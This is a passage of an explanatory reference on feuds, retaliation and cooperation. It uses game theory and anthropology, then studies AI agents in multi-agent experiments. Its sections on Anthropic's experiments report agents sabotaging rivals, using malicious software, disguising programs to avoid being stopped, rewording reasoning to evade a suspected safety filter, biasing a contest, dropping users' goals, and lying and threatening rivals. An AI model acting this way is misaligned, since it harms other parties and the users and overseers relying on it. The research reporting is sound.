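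People were worse at avoiding these cycles when they disagreed about what was fair. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave some members of a group a larger benefit from the project than others. Equal contributions then led to unequal earnings, so people could reasonably defend more than one rule. Punishment became much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a series of retaliations. The threat of this kept contributions up, but the costs of retaliation cancelled the gains. This resembles the fence example, in which each side enforces a rule that the other doesn't accept.

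A harsher game produced far more retaliation. In *Vendettas* (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2014), two players each began with some chance of winning a prize and could act aggressively towards each other. Retaliation led to the worst possible outcome in two thirds of cases, even when aggression brought no immediate gain. In the 2010 working paper, the figure was 60 to 80 per cent, whether or not the players started with equal chances. Negative emotions mattered a good deal. Rivals for a prize have no common project to protect, which may be why they were much less careful than the members of Nikiforakis and Engelmann's groups.

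Emotion also seems to drive counter-punishment in the public-goods game. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had teams of three discuss each decision and classified what they said. Teams punished mainly because low contributions annoyed them, and counter-punished mainly because they were annoyed at being punished. Deciding as a team rather than individually made little difference to the results. This makes it less likely that discussing a decision with one's own side is enough to restrain retaliation.

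Talking to the other side is more promising. *Counter-Punishment, Communication and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto and Solaz, 2016) tested this with 192 students in Valencia, who kept the same groups and identifying numbers for 30 rounds. Some could say how much everyone should contribute and give a reason when they punished. Others had to write a message to anyone they counter-punished. Either kind of communication raised contributions and earnings, and using both together added nothing. There was also some evidence that communication reduced counter-punishment. A message may help, but only if the target believes it, because it tells them which rule the punisher is enforcing and so makes them less likely to mistake the punishment for an attack.

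### Everyone else

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the two players have moves and scores, so the game cannot represent a third party such as the payroll company's agent. The public-goods groups had four members, but unlike Gluckman's wives, uncles and neighbours, these members had no ties to lose with each other outside the common project. Hugh-Jones and Leroch point out in *Intergroup revenge* that people retaliate against whole groups as well as against the person who harmed them, so even an unwilling bystander may be drawn into the quarrel.

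## When a tie restrains retaliation and when it draws more parties in

A man whose relatives ask him to help them retaliate can lose something either way. If he refuses, he may offend his relatives, and if he joins in, he may lose friends on the other side. A simple rule, which is this reference's own illustration, compares the two. He joins if

*s* + *p* > *v*

where *s* is the reward for showing solidarity, *p* is the penalty for refusing, and *v* is the value of the ties that joining would destroy.

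Suppose a man's brothers want to attack his wife's family. If he joins them, he gains standing worth 2 points. If he refuses, he loses their help with his herd, worth 3. Together these give him 5 points of reason to join, but joining would lose him the goodwill of his wife's family, worth 8, so he stays out. His unmarried brother faces the same reward and penalty but has no goodwill to lose, so he joins. The rule predicts only who stays out, while Gluckman thought that such people would also argue for a settlement. A man might stay out without doing so.

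The value *v* includes only what joining would destroy, which can be much less than the tie is worth. If the wife's family would turn against the man anyway, because he is the killer's brother, he saves nothing by staying out. If there is an even chance that they would, *v* falls from 8 to 4, and he joins. So how well a tie restrains him depends partly on how the other side treats people who refuse to fight. When the Lion clan of the Tonga shunned all its neighbours from the killer's clan, the innocent ones gained nothing by holding back, although they still had a reason to want a settlement.

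### How the same tie can recruit

Suppose the payroll company's agent values the bank's data at 8 and the insurer's test server at 5. As long as neither side asks anything of it, *s* and *p* are zero and it stays out. If the bank's agent threatens to withhold the data unless the payroll agent drops the insurer, *p* rises to 8, which is more than 5, and the payroll agent gives in, even though its tie to the bank is worth the same as before. A tie that makes someone want peace also lets the other party demand help. If the insurer's agent makes a matching threat, the payroll agent must lose one tie and will keep the more valuable one, much as the weakest tie gave way in Marvel and colleagues' three-party equation.

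A tie can also draw a party into a quarrel by making it a target. If the insurer's agent treats everyone who deals with the bank as an enemy, it may block the payroll agent without warning. The payroll agent has then already lost the server, so *v* is zero, and it has its own reason to retaliate. Blocking without warning is worse for peace than threatening to block, because a threatened party may still be able to bargain.

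Allies who have promised to help each other face a further penalty for refusing, because a state that abandons one ally may lose the confidence of the rest. A state with five allies, each worth 3 to it, could lose as much as 15 by refusing a single call for help. Such a promise may well deter the first attack, but if the attack comes anyway, more parties fight. The Yanomamö groups that exchanged wives and then raided together had ties of this sort.

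A tie to the other side restrains people best if the tie is valuable, if the other side spares those who stay out of the fight, and if their own side tolerates their refusal to join it. Gluckman's description of the Nuer made the first condition fairly clear, but he said much less about the other two.

### How many further acts each act provokes

A quarrel spreads if *m*, the average number of further acts that each act of retaliation provokes, is greater than one. If the injured side asks five people to retaliate after every act, and each does so with probability 0.3, then *m* is 5 × 0.3, or 1.5. If ties to the other side halve the probability to 0.15, *m* is 0.75. The table shows the average number of acts at each step, beginning with the original offence.

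| Probability that each person acts | Offence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 171 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 3.8 |

When *m* is below 1, the average total number of acts is 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *m*). If *m* is 0.75, the average is four acts, including the offence. When *m* is above 1, the sum grows without limit, although in a real quarrel the parties eventually run out of people, targets or patience.

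The same formula covers the two-party echo, where *m* is 1 for two tit-for-tat players and two thirds for generous players who forgive a third of defections.

Retaliation can die out even if only some people have friends on the other side. If two of the five people always refuse and the other three each act with probability 0.3, *m* is 0.9 and the series dies out after ten acts on average. If only one refuses, *m* is 1.2. A few well-placed marriages could therefore make a large difference, while more might add little.

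But ties can also lead each side to ask more people for help. Suppose new marriages and alliances halve the probability that each person acts, from 0.3 to 0.15, but double the number of people asked, from five to ten. Then *m* is still 1.5. At a probability of 0.15, *m* stays below 1 only if a side asks six people or fewer. Gluckman's argument holds only if ties reduce people's willingness to fight by a larger factor than they increase the number of people asked, and we can't tell whether they do by counting marriages.

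Individual series also vary widely around these averages. With a probability of 0.15, there is a 44 per cent chance that nobody responds to the offence, but an unlucky series can go on for much longer than four acts. With a probability of 0.3, about 32 per cent of series still die out by chance. An observer who sees one feud end quickly therefore learns very little about whether the next one will.

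These figures assume that the five people decide independently. Relatives who talk it over may all act or all do nothing. If there is a 30 per cent chance that all five act and a 70 per cent chance that nobody does, *m* is still 1.5, but about 80 per cent of series die out. The rest spread five acts at a time, so a community like this could look peaceful for years and still be in danger.

### When everyone punishes

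Economists have studied communities in which the threat of spreading retaliation keeps people honest. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each knows only what happened in their own meetings. Pei (2023) explains the reasoning in *Lecture 16*, a set of slides for economics students. In every round, each person plays a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner. Players don't know who their partner is and can't see what happens in other pairs. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who meets a defection defects in every later round, whoever the partner is.

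In a group of 100, one person defects in the first round, and their partner starts defecting too. Both then cause others to defect, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until defectors start meeting each other. By this report's estimate, about half the group is defecting after six rounds and nearly everyone after nine or ten. The original defector gains a little at first but soon meets people who defect in return. If people care enough about later rounds, the loss outweighs the gain and nobody defects in the first place.

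Someone who meets the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating rather than carry out this threat, because defecting would hasten the collapse of a community that still treats them well. Kandori could make them retaliate only by assuming that cooperating with a defector brings a very large loss, and Pei notes that the loss required becomes implausibly large in big groups. This reluctance is a problem for Kandori because a threat that nobody will carry out doesn't deter defection. In Gluckman's argument, the same reluctance helps end feuds. It could well make a first offence more tempting and also make a long feud less likely.

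Once the threat fails, a single defection, even an accidental one, eventually ends all cooperation. In a passage quoted in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), Kandori conceded that "innocent players will necessarily be punished", and suspected that this fragility was why such norms are rare.

In 1994 Glenn Ellison proposed a remedy that Pei also explains. After each round, a public random signal may trigger an amnesty, and everyone then cooperates again. If the chance of an amnesty is one in four, a breakdown lasts four rounds on average. The amnesty also makes people more willing to punish, because punishing does less lasting damage. Ellison proved that, with the right chance of an amnesty, sufficiently patient people can sustain cooperation whatever the gains and losses from defecting, and that this cooperation survives rare, independent mistakes. A Nuer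 settlement similarly covered all the killer's kin at once, but somebody had to negotiate and pay for it.

An amnesty doesn't help against people who always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that, if people are anonymous and each has some fixed chance of being a constant defector, cooperation becomes impossible as the group grows, however patient the others are. Because nobody knows how many constant defectors there are, one more defector hardly changes how the community behaves, so an ordinary member can defect without much consequence. The best group size is roughly one divided by the chance that a member is a constant defector. If one person in fifty is, that suggests groups of about fifty, though people would then lose whatever they could have gained by dealing with outsiders.

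Names alone do not help much either, because it takes a long time to learn from experience who the defectors are. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that sharing information helps. If partners compare blacklists before each meeting and defect only against people on them, the group can identify defectors in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of its size. For 1,000 people, that is very roughly seven rounds instead of a thousand. Kandori had already shown that any mutually beneficial outcome is possible if people systematically update labels such as a reputation or a licence. But a false accusation would also spread quickly through such a system, and these results do not account for the quarrels it might start.

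Mistakes are a bigger problem for a community than for two partners who deal only with each other. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied meetings that can fail even when both people cooperate. Others can see that a meeting failed but not why. A failure may lead two fixed partners to stop cooperating, but in a community it also leads other people to defect on them, and those people then have failures on their own records. The best arrangement that Fudenberg and Wolitzky considered punishes a failure only some of the time.

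Their formula gives the largest share of meetings in which both people cooperate. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, when mutual cooperation is worth 1, and let *r* be the chance that a meeting succeeds if both cooperate. The share is the square of

(1 + *g*)/2 + √[((1 + *g*)/2)² − *g*/*r*]

If *g* is 0.2, people can cooperate in about 94 per cent of meetings when 90 per cent of meetings succeed, and in 58 per cent when 60 per cent succeed. Cooperation is still possible in about 36 per cent of meetings when the success rate is just above 56 per cent, but in none when it is just below. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is better suited to low-stakes dealings. Drawing third parties into a punishment seems hardest to justify when the temptation is large and honest failures are common, which may also be when people feel most in need of help.

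### When one relationship protects another

Two parties often have more than one relationship, and either can threaten to end all of them if the other misbehaves in one. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked when this threat makes cooperation easier. They studied firms that compete in several markets and cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense, but the reasoning also applies to neighbours who trade and share a pasture.

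Suppose one neighbour could gain 4 by cheating in trade but would lose future trade worth 10. By cheating over the pasture, the neighbour could gain 9 but would lose future grazing worth only 5. If the relationships are separate, the neighbour trades honestly and cheats over the pasture. If cheating in either ends both, the neighbour can gain at most 13 and would lose 15, so both relationships survive. Trading honestly is worth 6 more than cheating in trade, which outweighs the net gain of 4 from cheating over the pasture.

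Linking two identical relationships adds nothing, because the temptation doubles along with the loss. If both were like the pasture, the neighbour would gain 18 by cheating and lose 10. If both were like the trade, each would have survived on its own. Bernheim and Whinston called this an "irrelevance result". By the same reasoning, a second marriage between two families, with the same benefits and temptations as the first, would add no restraint, though a different kind of tie might.

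Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with two firms that share a market's profits equally. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards. Let δ be the value of a dollar next period compared with a dollar today. The firms can keep prices high if δ is at least 0.5. In a second market, each round counts for δ² as much as the one before, so they need δ² to be at least 0.5, which means a δ of at least 0.707. If they link the markets, they can keep prices high in both as long as δ + δ² is at least 1, which is true from a δ of about 0.618. Linking would therefore let firms with a δ of 0.65 keep prices high in both markets instead of only the first.

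This assumes that each firm knows what the other has done. Thomas then supposes that each market has a one in four chance of a bad result that looks like cheating, and that such a result ends cooperation in that market.

| | Both relationships continue | One continues | Neither continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

When the relationships are linked, one misfortune ends both, though misfortune is no more common. On average, 1.5 relationships survive if they are separate and about 1.1 if they are linked. The firms could do better with a rule that is more lenient after one bad result and harsher after two. The economists Gertner and McCutcheon had found that, with uncertainty, even identical markets can benefit from a link. Thomas found that linking helps only if bad results are common enough. If they are rare, a firm can cheat in one market,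 count on the other going well and blame bad luck.

The irrelevance result also depends on gains and losses adding up. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, found that linking always strengthens restraint if each extra gain matters less than the one before. For example, a family that loses one of its two sources of food can live on the other, but losing both at once is a disaster. Cheating on both partners also brings less than twice the benefit of cheating on one. The Nuer may have depended on their neighbours in this way, and Stirling's Turkish households much less so.

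In all these examples, the party tempted to cheat is also the one that would lose the other relationship. In a feud, these are often different people. A young man may gain prestige by killing someone, while his married brother loses his relationship with his in-laws. The brother's marriage can restrain the young man only if he cares about his brother or his brother can stop him.

### Collective liability

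Collective liability gives the brother a reason to try. Suppose a young man would gain 10 by attacking someone, but each of his group's 20 members, including him, would lose 3. He would come out 7 ahead while the others would lose 57 between them, so they have a strong reason to prevent the attack. They are also more likely than any outsider to know he is planning it. If the victim's family can't tell which member of the group was responsible, collective liability may be the only threat they can make.

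Still, each relative has only 3 at stake. If anyone who confronted the young man would lose 5 by doing so, everybody might wait for somebody else to act. An elder with the authority to stop him easily, or a husband with much more than 3 at stake, can solve this problem. Cross-cutting ties and collective liability therefore work better together, because liability gives many people a small reason to intervene and the ties may give a few people a large one.

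The same rule makes targets of people who have done nothing, which is unjust and can spread the violence. An innocent cousin's death gives his wife, children and in-laws a new grievance, so *m* may rise. And once a feud has begun, the risk of being killed gives a cousin a reason to stay out of the fighting only if avengers are less likely to kill him when he does.

If avengers pursue only the original disputants, as in the planned attacks Stirling recorded, fewer new people become victims, but the disputants' relatives have less reason to calm anyone down.

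Paying in cattle avoids some of this difficulty. If a killer's ten closest households must find forty cattle between them, each loses about four and has a reason to watch its young men, but no innocent person dies. The payment restrains people only if it hurts those who could have prevented the killing, and it no longer hurt the richest western Dinka families.

### Letting each group punish its own

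In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled two ethnic groups whose members deal with each other as well as among themselves. People know how members of their own group have behaved, but can't tell members of the other group apart. The two main ways of keeping the peace are then collective retaliation and an alternative that needs no friendships between the groups.

One way to prevent disputes between groups relies on fear of a spiral. Liability is collective, so if anyone in group A cheats a member of group B, all of B's members stop cooperating with all of A's, without exception. Everybody knows that a private dispute would quickly spread, so people take care not to start one.

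The other is *in-group policing*, in which each group punishes its own offenders and the other group holds back. A member of B injured by someone in A does nothing, justifiably expecting A to find and punish the culprit. Fearon and Laitin gave examples of both from real ethnic relations.

The spiral and in-group policing look the same until someone offends, and then they differ greatly. Suppose, using this reference's own numbers, that two groups have 50 members each, that each person commits an accidental offence about once in 1,000 weeks, and that every punishment lasts ten weeks. Among the 100 people, there is an accident roughly every ten weeks. Under the spiral, an average of ten weeks of peace is followed by ten weeks of hostility, so relations are broken off about half the time. Under in-group policing, about one person in a hundred is being punished at any moment, and everyone else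 carries on as usual.

In-group policing is also quite a strong deterrent if people depend mostly on their own group. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, observe that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups, where members can accurately see how each person behaves. This deterrent relies on ties inside each group, which spread news of an offence and give the offender something to lose. A badly divided group may be unable to agree on punishing anyone, though Gluckman thought that divisions within a group helped to keep the peace.

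Fearon and Laitin's arrangement fails if a group protects its offenders, which it may do when it doesn't regard the act as an offence. It can also fail when both groups do what it requires. If A punishes a thief privately, B may conclude that A has done nothing and retaliate. A will then see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. A woman from B who has married into A could tell her brothers that the punishment took place. The arrangement doesn't require her, but it would probably be safer with her there, even if she couldn't persuade anyone to settle.

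## What AI agents do when they clash

The quarrel between the bank's agent and the insurer's agent is invented, but Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has staged one much like it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, so at most one could succeed. Each copy worked on its own computer, and the program ran on a fourth that all three could reach. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested, for four hours each time.

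### Sabotage and truces

Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, although those agents were only following their own instructions. The agents began to sabotage each other by stopping each other's programs and cutting off each other's access, and they disguised their own programs to protect them. They went on to use increasingly aggressive malicious software. A mistake about who is at fault can keep two contrite players retaliating forever, and these agents started with a similar mistake.

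Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

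Runs with Mythos 5 had a high share of truces, but the agents did not always behave peacefully before reaching one. In some runs with Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout, and all three agreed to a truce. Such runs are counted as truces because only the final outcome is recorded, even though two agents lost access along the way.

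Force can also end a clash between agents more completely than it ends a feud. A man killed in a feud leaves relatives to avenge him, but in this experiment nobody else acted for an agent that lost its access. If each agent had belonged to a company with a dozen others, locking one out might only have drawn the rest into the clash.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes they left with the shared code, removed their malicious software, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity", and admitted that it had behaved badly. Asking a person to decide is closer to going to court than to settling a feud among themselves.

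In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program.

This was a real settlement, reached by a procedure that all three agents had accepted beforehand. But the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for, and one competitor had tried to bias the contest. The users might have objected to either. A Nuer family that accepted cattle gave up its own claim to revenge, but the claim these agents gave up, to a program in Go or TypeScript, belonged to their users.

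The three agents in the experiment wanted incompatible things, and unlike Gluckman's peacemakers, none had a friendly tie to another that it could lose by fighting. In a signed network they would be three mutual enemies. Two of them could in principle have joined against the third, as balance theory would predict, but Anthropic's four outcomes do not distinguish such alliances. So neither the truces nor the older models' failures are evidence about whether cross-cutting ties restrain AI agents, though the truces do show that a model can reach one without such ties.

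The agents did share the program itself. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access and noted that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. The damage to the shared program was therefore a reason to use force. Shared property can have the same effect among people. Two brothers who depend on one well have a reason to make peace, but either may also decide that the quickest way to protect the well is to keep the other away from it.

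### Why some models settled and others did not

Anthropic suspects that the outcome depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. In the successful runs, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Recognising this would be enough to stop a retaliation cycle that began because one agent misread another's motives.

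The second is how a model balances independence against caution. Developers want an agent to overcome obstacles without constantly asking for help, but they also want it to stop when an obstacle turns out to be somebody else's work. An agent that is good at overcoming obstacles can do more damage when it fails to stop. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked others out before making peace, so they were not simply better at avoiding conflict. It concluded that greater intelligence, or good behaviour in each model separately, does not automatically lead to coordination.

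In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts more emphasis on training. Anderson warns that as training rewards agents more aggressively for reaching their goals, small mistakes may set off surprising conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate. Training agents to compete could also teach them to threaten and exploit each other. In Anderson's example, Claude models in a simulated business contest lied and threatened their rivals. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to make the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out the training responsible for it.

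If training can produce threats, it can presumably produce truces as well. A forum post with the same title as Anthropic's report, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, says it is unclear whether Mythos 5's cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic trained the model to cooperate. The difference matters for predicting whether later models will cooperate too. Cooperation that comes from better reasoning about other agents might carry over to new situations, but cooperation that comes from practising truces might fail when the situation looks different. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it compared finished models that differed in many ways.

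### An accident with mathematics problems

Anthropic wrote that a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment. It may have meant an incident that its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had described two months earlier, in which Mythos 5 agents used internally at Anthropic were solving mathematics problems. The software that launched the agents sometimes accidentally put several in the same working folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could use an outside service.

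Many of the agents then stopped the ones they were sharing with and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. Some disguised their programs or launched decoys. Anthropic called such behaviour very rare, and this was the only case it had observed. Automatic monitoring of most of the model's internal use found the case, so we can't infer from it how often agents clash without monitoring.

Here the agents' instructions did not conflict, unlike in the language experiment, where somebody had to lose. All the agents could have solved their problems by taking turns with the tools. So agents can fight even when sharing would be fairly easy, if nobody has told them that they are sharing.

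Some of the agents didn't realise that they had opponents. They assumed that an automatic safety filter was stopping their programs because of particular words in their reasoning, so they decided to use other words. An agent that makes this mistake doesn't know of anyone to retaliate against or make peace with. This may help explain why Anthropic reported no truce in the incident, although the same model reached one in nearly every run of the later experiment. The number of agents may also have mattered, since three agents can agree much more easily than a crowd whose members come and go.

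### Retaliation or rivalry

An agent that stops another agent's program may be retaliating for an earlier attack or only removing an obstacle. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but they lead to different behavior. An agent that is only removing obstacles will attack another agent that has never harmed it if that agent is in the way, and it has no reason to continue once the way is clear. An agent that retaliates may spare agents that have never harmed it and keep punishing an attacker that no longer obstructs it.

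To help distinguish rivalry over the program from retaliation, the researchers could tell all three agents halfway through a run to use the same language. If the sabotage stopped at once, rivalry was probably the cause. If it continued, the agents were retaliating for past harm. Anthropic did not describe such a test, so we have to rely on what the agents wrote and did.

Most of this evidence suggests rivalry rather than a feud. The reasoning that Anthropic quoted is about getting one version of the program running and keeping it running, and none of it mentions retaliation. Some agents that had locked others out later restored their access, which would be odd if the lockouts were meant as punishment. However, Anthropic quoted only a few passages from hundreds of runs. The agents also believed that the others were obstructing them deliberately, and among people that belief often turns a rivalry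 into a feud. In the Turkish village of Elbashï, for example, Hasan first wanted a neighbour's door blocked up and later shot the neighbour's son.

Agents can badly harm each other without retaliating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to send jobs through a system with limited capacity, and each kept asking it to accept its own jobs. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Hammond and colleagues would call this a conflict, because the agents could all have done better by taking turns.

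If agents mostly fight over goals, compensation will not settle much. Bloodwealth pays for a past injury, and the two families can then go their separate ways. Suppose the insurer's agent restores the bank's week of changes and apologises. The two sides still disagree about whether the slow function should stay in the library, and they may start fighting again the next day. They need a rule for who decides what goes into the library. The Mythos 5 agents' contest provided such a rule, and so does asking a person. A third party with ties to both sides could still help, but it would have to propose a decision about the code as well as compensation for the damage.

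### When undoing is not fighting

Researchers had a related argument in 2017 about Wikipedia's bots, much simpler programs that make routine edits such as repairing links. In *Even good bots fight*, Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits only 3 times. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted this as conflict between programs whose makers all meant well.

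R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated the analysis later that year, but they also looked at what the edits were for. They concluded that the overwhelming majority were routine and often cooperative work. For example, when editors rename an article, a bot updates the old links to point to the new title. If the editors later restore the old name, another bot changes the links back. This looks like a conflict in a count of undone edits, although both bots did what the editors wanted. Geiger and Halfaker found some real conflicts between bots, but these were rare.

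Their reanalysis is a reason for caution when looking for retaliation in the records of AI agents. A log might record that one agent deleted another's file 40 times, but not whether the file was in the way, out of date or the subject of a quarrel. Unlike the bots, agents built on language models write out some of their reasoning. But that reasoning can be wrong about the cause of the trouble, as it was when Mythos 5 agents blamed a safety filter.

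### Language models in repeated games

Laboratory games avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers decide what counts as harm and know who moved first. Even so, what looks like retaliation may be something else. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds each. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). When the players could not send messages, Qwen and Granite changed their move in more than nine rounds out of ten.

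Both Qwen players switched between cooperating and defecting every round in 591 of 600 games of Harmony, even though cooperating in Harmony gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In about three quarters of those 591 games, they switched in step, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. In these games, each player defected just after its partner had cooperated and cooperated just after its partner had defected, which is the reverse of tit for tat.

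In the other quarter of the games, the two players alternated out of step, which looks exactly like the endless retaliation between two tit-for-tat players after one mistake. But since the same model alternated in step so often, it was probably just alternating in these games too. A researcher who saw only the out-of-step games could easily have mistaken this habit for revenge.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for retaliation in a public-goods game with punishment, similar to those Nikiforakis used with people. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each size, Teo correlated the punishment a player received in one round with the punishment it dealt out in the next. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.12, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Punishment didn't raise contributions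 either. In the final round, players contributed up to 2.3 tokens less when punishment was possible, whereas people in comparable experiments contributed about 12 tokens more.

The design gave the models little chance to retaliate, though Teo took the weak correlation as a sign that they do not. Players were told that nobody would know who had punished whom. When a model chose whom to punish, its instructions listed what each member had contributed in that round but left out any earlier punishment. A person in that position could not have retaliated against a particular punisher either. The result does show that these models can punish for reasons unrelated to revenge, since two of the model sizes punished high contributors heavily in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

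An older and larger model provides better evidence of retaliation. Elif Akata and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), found that if GPT-4's partner in the prisoner's dilemma defected once, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round, even if the partner went back to cooperating. Kandori used the same rule for whole communities. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models differ a great deal in how often they cooperate. Teo cites a 2026 comparison by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least.

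### Attacking first

An agent may also attack first because it fears that the other will. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested this with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each period, two copies of a model chose whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for each copy were attacking a peaceful opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The game ended at the first attack, so neither copy could retaliate.

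When the players did not know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack, and 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period. GPT-5's stated reason in one game was that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst result. When the players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. Both sides expect an attack in the last period because there is no future left to protect. That removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Two agents that expect to deal with each other only until a task is finished are in a similar position.

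Adding a third player raised the share of games with an attack to 81 per cent. Some increase was likely simply because one more player could attack. But Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic two-player game, attacked in 30 per cent of its three-player games, so the extra player must also have changed Sonnet's choices. These third players had no ties to anyone, so they gave the others another possible attacker to guard against but nothing more to lose by fighting.

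### What messages change

Three of these experiments on language models, including one described below, compared games with and without messages. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested four older models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The first game was the Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. The second was a ten-round public-goods game with punishment, in which each token a player contributed became either 1.6 or 4 tokens for the group to share.

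| Experiment | Measure | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and colleagues, four games | Moves that differ from the player's last one | 63.8% | 18.9% |
| Chupilkin, two players | Games that end in an attack | 65% | 42.5% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, Stag Hunt | Players who cooperate | 0% | 96.7% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, tokens grow to 1.6 | Share contributed | 48% | 71% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, tokens grow to 1.6 | Average earnings | 184.4 | 127.5 |
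| Madmoun and Lahlou, tokens grow to 4 | Share contributed | 55% | 100% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, tokens grow to 4 | Average earnings | 457.9 | 480.0 |

The Stag Hunt result is the most dramatic, and one word from each player was enough to produce it. But players in that game want the same thing and only need to know that the others will join in, so the result is weak evidence about agents whose goals conflict.

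In Chupilkin's experiment, first-period attacks fell from 51 to 33 in 80 games when players could exchange messages. The content of the messages can't have caused that fall, because players wrote them while choosing their actions and could read each other's only from the next period on. Knowing they would be able to talk seems to have been enough to make the models more peaceful, perhaps because it made the game look more like a continuing relationship. In some of the games that continued, GPT-5 players proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a turn in advance, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack.

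In the punishment game, messages could also make things worse. When each contributed token grew to 1.6, messages raised contributions but cut average earnings by almost a third. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. The players must have spent and destroyed many more tokens through punishment, because exploitation only moves tokens between players, and each extra token contributed made the group 0.6 tokens richer. When a player announces that it will contribute, the others may hold it to that and punish it if it falls short.

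Messages raised earnings in Andrighetto and Solaz's experiment with students, perhaps because they explained a rule or a punishment. A promise of cooperation may only raise expectations. So between the bank's agent and the insurer's agent, a note saying that the function slowed down payments might do more to prevent retaliation than a general assurance of goodwill.

Talking also lets agents agree on something harmful, such as keeping prices high. Even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could exchange messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

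## What ties between AI agents do

In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, the agents had no friends among their rivals, so the experiment can't show how an agent behaves when two of its friends fall out. In other experiments, researchers told language models which agents were friends and which were enemies, then checked whether these ties changed as structural balance theory predicts.

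### Do agents move toward balance?

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, put three copies of a model in a triad and let them revise their ties for ten rounds. A's tie to B could be positive while B's tie to A was negative, so the three agents had six ties and 64 possible starting patterns. Each pattern was run ten times. In every round, each agent read whether certain ties were positive or negative and then set its own ties to the other two.

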